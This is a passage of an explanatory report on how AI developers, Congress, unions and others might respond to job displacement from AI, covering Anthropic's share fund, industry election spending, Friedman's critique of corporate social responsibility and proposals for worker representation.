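Shares are a sensible but limited way to fund help for displaced workers. If AI replaces many workers and Anthropic profits from it, the fund will be worth most when those workers most need the money. But competition could make AI so cheap that workers lose their jobs while developers earn little, and the shares would then lose value just when workers need help.

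Anthropic has not reserved any part of the fund for displaced workers. It owns the fund outright, and its board will decide how to spend the money until the board approves separate governance rules. Four people will then make those decisions: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the board.

Anthropic also counts its seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth, and the shares it donates to match employees' gifts. Together with the fund, these come to about 20% of the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders can withdraw their pledges, and they and the employees can choose causes unrelated to work.

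Before the announcement, Windfall Trust had suggested that Anthropic could show its framework was a credible commitment, and not just talk, by sharing equity with the public when it listed its shares. The company has partly passed that test because it gave up a large amount of equity, but the public has no right to any of it.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The larger technology companies have mostly paid for training. In July 2025 Microsoft promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, community colleges and non-profits, to help 20 million people earn credentials in AI skills. That August Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities. Google's charitable arm had already announced a $75 million fund in 2024 to teach AI skills to a million Americans.

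These sums are larger than Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships, but they include the value of the companies' own products. They help people who will keep or find jobs that use AI, but do little for an agent whose occupation is disappearing.

In December 2023, Microsoft agreed with the AFL-CIO to share information about AI trends with union leaders and to let workers' views influence how it develops the technology. The agreement is somewhat similar to the Norwegian data agreements, but it gives workers no legal rights. It also does not guarantee that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. Garekar reports that the AFL-CIO was asking for such guarantees by June 2026.

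In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wanted to give everyone a personal AI. He said others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output." The letter included no programme or money for displaced workers, and no way to check whether Meta's products were helping people keep their jobs.

### How much the money could do

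Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering. Zinner reports that, with the private sale and the sale of extra shares, the company estimates it will keep about $117 billion after costs. The table compares Anthropic's two main commitments with these amounts and with the cost of paying displaced workers $30,000 each for a year.

| Compared with | Amount | Research and fellowships ($350 million) | Share fund ($70.3 billion at the offer price) |
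|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public offering | $81 billion | 0.4% | 87% |
| What Anthropic expected to keep in all | $117 billion | 0.3% | 60% |
| Bills due under contract within a year | $70.7 billion | 0.5% | 99% |
| A year's support for 1 million workers | $30 billion | 1.2% | 234% |
| A year's support for 14 million workers | $420 billion | 0.1% | 17% |

The $350 million makes sense as a budget for learning what works, but as income support it would pay fewer than 12,000 people for a year. Garekar reports that AI had eliminated more than 115,000 American jobs by early June 2026, and supporting that many people for a year would cost about $3.5 billion. The count may be too high, since employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

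The share fund could help many people in a limited shock. It could support 2.3 million people for a year if Anthropic spent all of it and could sell the shares without lowering their price. If Anthropic instead spent 4% a year to make the fund last, it could support about 94,000 people at a time. In the extreme scenario for 2030, with 14 million more people unemployed, the whole fund would support them for two months.

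Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, told Gamboa that she doubted any AI company would willingly set aside enough to support everyone affected. Her doubt is reasonable for a large shock, since even Anthropic's entire value at the offer price, about $1.4 trillion, would pay for only a little over three years of support at that level.

### Pacing, steering and the case for uniform rules

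Anthropic has promised least about the speed of its own rollout. In its framework, Anthropic supports government regulations and incentives to manage the pace of job displacement once unemployment reaches about 10%, provided they apply to all firms. It doesn't specify the rules, which might include longer notice before layoffs or a limit on how many people a large employer can dismiss in a quarter.

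Such rules would come rather late if they took effect only at 10% unemployment. The American rate has reached that level only three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020. If it rose from 4.5% by half a percentage point a month, it would take 11 months to reach 10%, and more than nine million more people would be unemployed by then. Congress would still have to pass a law, unless it had already passed one with an automatic trigger.

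Anthropic wants uniform rules because it fears losing customers to rivals. That fear is a good reason for a developer not to slow down alone, but a less convincing reason to put off other tasks. Publishing usage data loses a developer few customers, and giving away shares does not force it to raise prices. Anthropic's 5% fund shows that a company can make a large gift without waiting for its competitors.

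Rules may be easier to apply uniformly to employers than to developers. If American law limited how quickly call centres could dismiss staff, the limit would apply whether they used Claude or a model downloaded from a Chinese company. Like the levy on calls, the limit would also have to cover call centres abroad that serve American customers.

The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory's team at Anthropic wants to test whether the company can direct its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory said. Anthropic also says it trains business customers to use AI and encourages them to retrain and redeploy their staff, but those customers can still lay people off, and Anthropic earns money either way.

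### What the companies have to do

Very few of these commitments are ones that a displaced worker could enforce.

| Commitment or proposal | Who must act | How firm it was by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% share fund | Anthropic | It has transferred the shares, but can choose how to use them |
| Further 2% additions to the fund | Anthropic's board | It decides each time |
| Founders' pledges of 80% | Each founder | They can withdraw them |
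| Research fund and Claude Corps | Anthropic | Public promises, with applications opened in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI's policy research grants | OpenAI | A public offer, with recipients not yet chosen in June 2026 |
| Investment accounts, wage insurance and longer benefits | Congress | Proposals |
| Public wealth fund and shift in taxes | Congress, with AI companies supplying some capital | Proposals |
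| Rules on the pace of displacement | Congress | Anthropic supports them on conditions |

Anthropic has one relevant legal duty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. Workers who lose their jobs to Claude might well fit that description.

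They could not sue, however, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can enforce the duty. In a listed company, those shareholders need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law also gives directors wide freedom in how they strike the balance.

Amodei accepts a firmer obligation on electricity. He writes in his essay that AI companies should pay for any increase in household power prices that their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has already pledged to do so. A utility can estimate that cost and bill the company. Nobody can yet calculate a developer's share of responsibility for a lost job as easily, and Anthropic has made no comparable promise to pay for the jobs its models replace.

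## Whether technologists should have a say in designing the response

Even if a developer promised to pay for the jobs its models replace, it might be the wrong party to decide how to spend the money. Some critics accept that developers have cash, data and skilled staff to offer, but object that nobody elected these companies, that they profit from automation, and that building models teaches people little about running a benefits system.

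### Friedman on unelected power

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against companies taking on social tasks. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he held that an executive works for the company's owners. An executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise, or the employees' if wages fall. In effect, the executive imposes a tax and decides how to use it. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit officials who tax and spend, but they don't limit an executive who does the same. Friedman concluded that if executives are to do the work of civil servants, they must be chosen through a political process.

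He expected people to reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislatures. He thought people who said this were in effect admitting that they had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get their way without one.

The argument matters for Anthropic's share fund because four people will eventually decide how to spend it, and at the offer price it was worth roughly five times what Congress gives the Department of Labor each year for its discretionary programmes. But Friedman allowed for owners who set up a corporation with aims other than profit, and he did not object to people giving away their own money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and investors in its public offering could read about the fund before they bought shares. The founders' personal pledges are gifts of their own money, so his objection does not cover them. Part of his complaint still applies, because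 shareholders' consent gives displaced workers no say in who receives help.

Friedman supported some public help. In 1962 he had proposed a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people whose income fell below a set level. A developer can publish a policy proposal and still leave the decision to Congress, as Friedman wanted. Publishing warnings and usage data is even easier to defend, because it costs shareholders little and commits nobody to a policy.

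*On the Social Responsibilities of Business*, a reply to Friedman, points out that companies already make policy decisions that affect the community when they set wages, prices and pollution levels. An AI developer that chooses a release date also decides how much notice call-centre agents will get, even if nobody at the company thinks about them. It cannot hand every such decision to voters, and American voters could not give it a complete mandate, because a dismissed agent in Manila has no vote in the United States.

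### An attempt at government by engineers

In the 1930s a group of American engineers argued that technicians should run industry. The economist Thorstein Veblen had suggested in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that a "soviet of technicians" could do this better than the owners did, though he thought it was far from politically possible. Howard Scott, who had formed a small alliance of engineers and scientists in New York in 1919, took up the idea. In 1932, with nearly a quarter of American workers unemployed, he and Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, formed the Committee on Technocracy. They argued that machines had made the existing economy unworkable, and for a few months newspapers wrote about them constantly.

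Scott wanted engineers to take control of the continent's industries. His organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, later published a plan under which everyone would receive an equal share of output in energy certificates instead of money. People would work about 660 hours a year, a third of a normal full-time job, and retire at 45. Only technical specialists would vote, and they would choose the leaders from among themselves.

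The Columbia group broke up in January 1933. Rautenstrauch did not share Scott's wish for complete control, and Scott, who claimed to have studied in Europe, turned out to have no formal higher education. The movement continued but never came close to power.

Elected officials gave industry a limited role in designing the response to unemployment in the 1930s. A committee under the labour secretary, Frances Perkins, drafted what became the Social Security Act of 1935, which established unemployment insurance. Its advisory council included union leaders and several employers, among them Gerard Swope of General Electric and Morris Leeds, a technologist whose company made automatic industrial controls. The council could only advise, and the committee overruled a narrow majority of its members who preferred a different form of unemployment insurance.

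No leading AI developer has asked for what Scott wanted. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that governments, workers, independent experts and the public should shape AI's future, "not any one company or organization." However, companies can influence governments without replacing them.

### Remedies that other people pay for

Friedman suspected that social responsibility was often a "cloak" for actions a company would take out of self-interest. An AI developer might, for example, recommend help for displaced workers that others would pay for.

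Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* reproduces Anthropic's list of possible funding sources, which includes a consumption tax and a levy on AI use. Under a 5% consumption tax, a displaced worker who spends $30,000 a year would pay up to $1,500, returning part of her benefit to the government. A levy on AI use would instead charge developers and their customers. Anthropic has not chosen between them, so it is too early to accuse it of shifting the cost. Its choice will be better evidence of its motives than its statements of concern.

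### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

A company could also express concern about AI in public while paying to defeat politicians who want to regulate it. Much of the money in American elections goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the November 2026 elections. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's $200 million fund for research on the economy. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters.

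The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI (Fortune, 2025). It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders together gave $50 million.

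OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that no outside group speaks for it. In June 2026 it published a policy agenda that supported New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced models (OpenAI, 2026). But its president helped fund Leading the Future, which opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the act. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him that year, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

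OpenAI and its president were also less separate than the company suggested. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had advised on creating the network. The company's statement did not mention this.

Some of OpenAI's staff objected, and their arguments seem to have had more effect than their donations could have. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told employees he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction." *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from the staff. Employees had far less money to spend than Brockman did. Inc. (2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. Guardrails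 Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, had received about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for the main super PAC on the other side.

Anthropic's spending matched its stated policy more closely. It wants stronger safeguards, and Dario Amodei has called a federal law that overrides state AI rules "too blunt." Rozen reports that the company gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes such a law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the wider Public First network. The restriction has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's policy advertising can free other donations for campaigns. The network spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest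 even if its spending matches its policy, because a large developer can often afford safety rules that would burden a smaller rival.

Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state politicians who favour the AI industry, and had committed about $65 million to them by early 2026. The company has published no plan for displaced workers, so there is little stated policy to compare with the spending.

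Most of this money concerned safety rules and states' power to make them, so it is only indirect evidence about income support. It could still affect workers. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook, which might also remove laws such as the Illinois limits on using AI in place of therapists and college teachers. OpenAI's agenda is narrower and would override only state laws that cover the same safety risks as a federal law.

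Federal lobbying is even harder for outsiders to check. Meta reported spending about $26 million on it in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Companies must disclose which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. A developer could praise wage insurance in public while lobbying against the tax that would fund it, and outsiders could not tell from its filings. Requiring companies to disclose their positions would be a simple way to test whether their lobbying matches their public statements.

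The election spending achieved less than critics feared. Stan reports that the two networks and other AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Chow (2026) likewise found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money spent in safe seats can't change who wins, though it might still earn a future legislator's goodwill.

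### Skill in models and skill in social insurance

Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to serve the social purposes they chose. He argued that someone who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to reduce inflation. An engineer who can train a language model may likewise not know why a wage insurance scheme works well in one country and poorly in another.

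Technologists can even misjudge work that their own machines are supposed to do. Thomas Kochan, who studies employment relations at MIT, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2021) that Elon Musk announced in 2016 that he would build the world's most automated car factory. Two years later Musk had to hire many people to produce the Model 3, and admitted that he had underrated human workers. General Motors had made a similar mistake with robots in the 1980s. Kochan thinks inventors usually lack both the knowledge and the incentive to see how people and machines could work together.

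A developer can hire economists, as Anthropic has, and Anthropic's framework cites both favourable and unfavourable studies of its own proposals. That answers part of the objection, although the company chooses which economists to hire and what to ask them. Developers have more trouble learning what the people who run benefits know. During the pandemic, for example, Congress had to settle for a flat supplement because the states' computers were outdated, and benefit officials were the people to ask about that obstacle. But replacing the old systems is a job for software engineers, so developers are better qualified to help deliver benefits than to decide who should get them.

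### Whether help weakens resistance

Some opponents of advanced AI worry instead that help for displaced workers would succeed, because workers with an income may accept a technology they would otherwise have stopped.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, build a strategy on this idea. They start from the possibility that advanced AI will destroy humanity and that only a lasting ban on developing it would remove the danger. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are too unpredictable for this. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and a very large one may come too late. Widespread job losses would be harder to explain away and could bring unions, and perhaps small businesses, into an international campaign against frontier AI research.

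The strategy requires the losses to come quickly. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." If automation is gradual, people find new jobs one at a time, governments make small concessions, and those still out of work may blame themselves. They suggest that people who want a ban might therefore support faster automation for a while and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income.

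Blocking displaced workers' benefits because their anger is useful would use them as a means to somebody else's end. Strikers also suffer for a cause, but they vote to strike and can vote to go back. A call-centre agent whose benefits the campaigners had blocked would not have agreed to anything. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the strategy might defeat itself if the public learned of it. That is a moral problem as well as a practical one, because the campaigners would have to hide their purpose from the people they were hurting.

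Sterri and Skjelbred call such strategies ethically dubious. In defence of the strategies, they point out that societies usually allow employers to harm workers through automation, largely because nearly everyone gains in the long run. But Sterri and Skjelbred want to stop the technology, so the agent could lose her job and never receive the gains that were supposed to justify her loss. They could reply that survival matters more than cheaper services. That reply depends on how likely unrest is to produce an enforceable ban, and they warn that unrest could instead bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder.

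Voters have also restricted AI without mass unemployment. In November 2026, local ballots across the United States included 41 measures on data centres. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that all but one went against the data centres, through moratoriums, bans and other limits in more than 30 localities. These votes suggest that opposition can grow while most people still have jobs, but they don't show that the public would support a ban on AI research, because opponents of local data centres mainly cite the environment and quality of life.

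A more moderate version of the worry is that a payment workers receive only if they accept the machines can buy their cooperation too cheaply. The Pacific longshoremen, for example, gave up their pay guarantee shortly before they needed it. Benefits without that condition avoid the problem. They may even make resistance easier, because a worker with six months of income can afford to strike or turn down a bad job.

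### Disclosing and paying without designing

A legislature could tax developers' profits and require them to report how customers use AI, but have its own officials design the programmes. A milder rule, following Thomas Watson's example on the automation commission, would have developers give evidence in public and stay out of the drafting when the subject was a tax or subsidy for AI.

Either arrangement needs officials who can tell when a developer's evidence is wrong. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The office published a study in 1986 on finding new work for displaced adults. It had about 140 permanent staff and cost roughly $22 million in its last full year. The $180 million that the AI industry gave to political groups would have funded it for about eight years at that rate.

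In a 2023 policy memo, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed a new centre of AI expertise in the federal government. It would advise agencies and states, for example on whether a product that claims to help teachers or nurses really does. OpenAI's agenda would strengthen the government's existing body for testing AI models, but to deal with security risks rather than employment.

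### A formal role for workers

Kochan wants employers to design work and technology together, and to involve the people whose jobs are at stake from the time the problem is defined, before anyone chooses a technology. Normally a vendor develops a tool and sells it to executives, who then adapt it to the business. Personnel managers learn about it late, when the main question left is how many workers lack the right skills or are no longer needed. Kochan cites research on car plants, office computers and medical records which found that technology raised productivity more when it was introduced together with changes in working practices.

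In the United States, workers have only a weak right to negotiate over the effects of new technology and no right to help design it. Kochan recommends changing the law to give unions advance notice of new technology and the right to bargain over its design, and to give workers without a union some kind of consultative body. He adds that workers need training before a system arrives, since they can't contribute much if they don't understand it. OpenAI also proposed formal channels for workers to influence how their employers use AI, but did not say what powers the workers should have.

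In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue from history that new machines brought broadly shared gains only when workers and other groups had enough power to demand a share. In Britain, for example, wages lagged behind output for a long time in the Luddites' era, and unions and voting reform later helped them catch up. Acemoglu and Johnson recommend stronger worker organisations, along with taxes and research funding that favour tools for workers. On this account, developers are a poor choice to plan adaptation alone because their outlook is one of the things other groups need to counterbalance.

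Under German law, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. If a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, the council can also require a "social plan" that compensates the workers. A common rule of thumb is half a month's pay for each year of service. If the 1,000 call-centre agents had worked for the firm for six years on average, they would receive an average of three months' pay, or $10,000 each. The total would be $10 million, the same as the cost of supporting them while they look for other work.

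The council cannot veto the cuts, and it represents only people who already work at the firm. A translator whose agency closes because its clients use chatbots is not represented by the clients' works councils, and neither is a graduate whom nobody hired. Both depend on legislation, so workplace representation can supplement the decisions of elected governments but cannot replace them.

### The views of unions, churches and the public

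Unions mostly want bargaining rights rather than a plan from developers. Kochan reports that UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, demanded that any organisation investing in new technology produce a "people plan" at the same time. The federation also wanted works councils to have wider responsibilities and managers to answer to workers for how they use workers' data. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published a list of principles in which it put collective bargaining first and asked for workers to have a voice in AI research and development. It directed much of the list at legislators.

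*Antiqua et Nova*, a document that two Vatican offices published in January 2025, calls for people to be accountable at every stage of using AI to make decisions. It warns that replacing workers could enrich a few people and impoverish many. In May 2025 Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on industrial labour defended workers' associations and the state's duty to protect the poor. Neither pope's statements rule out help from developers, but the Catholic tradition gives the main tasks to governments, employers and workers' own organisations.

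Polls about who should act depend heavily on which choices people are offered.

| Poll of American adults | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, May 2017 | If machines take many human jobs, who has the obligation: government, even if taxes rise substantially, or individuals, for their own finances? | Government 50%, individuals 49% |
| Pew, May 2017 | Should there be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines? | Yes 58%, no 41% |
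| Gallup and Northeastern University, autumn 2017 | Do you support a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI? | Yes 48%, no 52% |
| Pew, August 2024 | Is your greater concern that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |

Gallup also asked supporters of a basic income who should pay for it. About 80% of them, or 38% of everyone in the poll, wanted higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. Fewer than half of the supporters were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. This is evidence of support for making companies pay, but the question didn't cover whether companies should help write the policy. Pew's question about obligations didn't include companies.

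In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. So people who distrust developers may not want to leave everything to Congress either.

Most voters have not made AI their priority either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll in October 2026 named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The question was open-ended, so someone worried about losing her job to AI may have answered "the economy".
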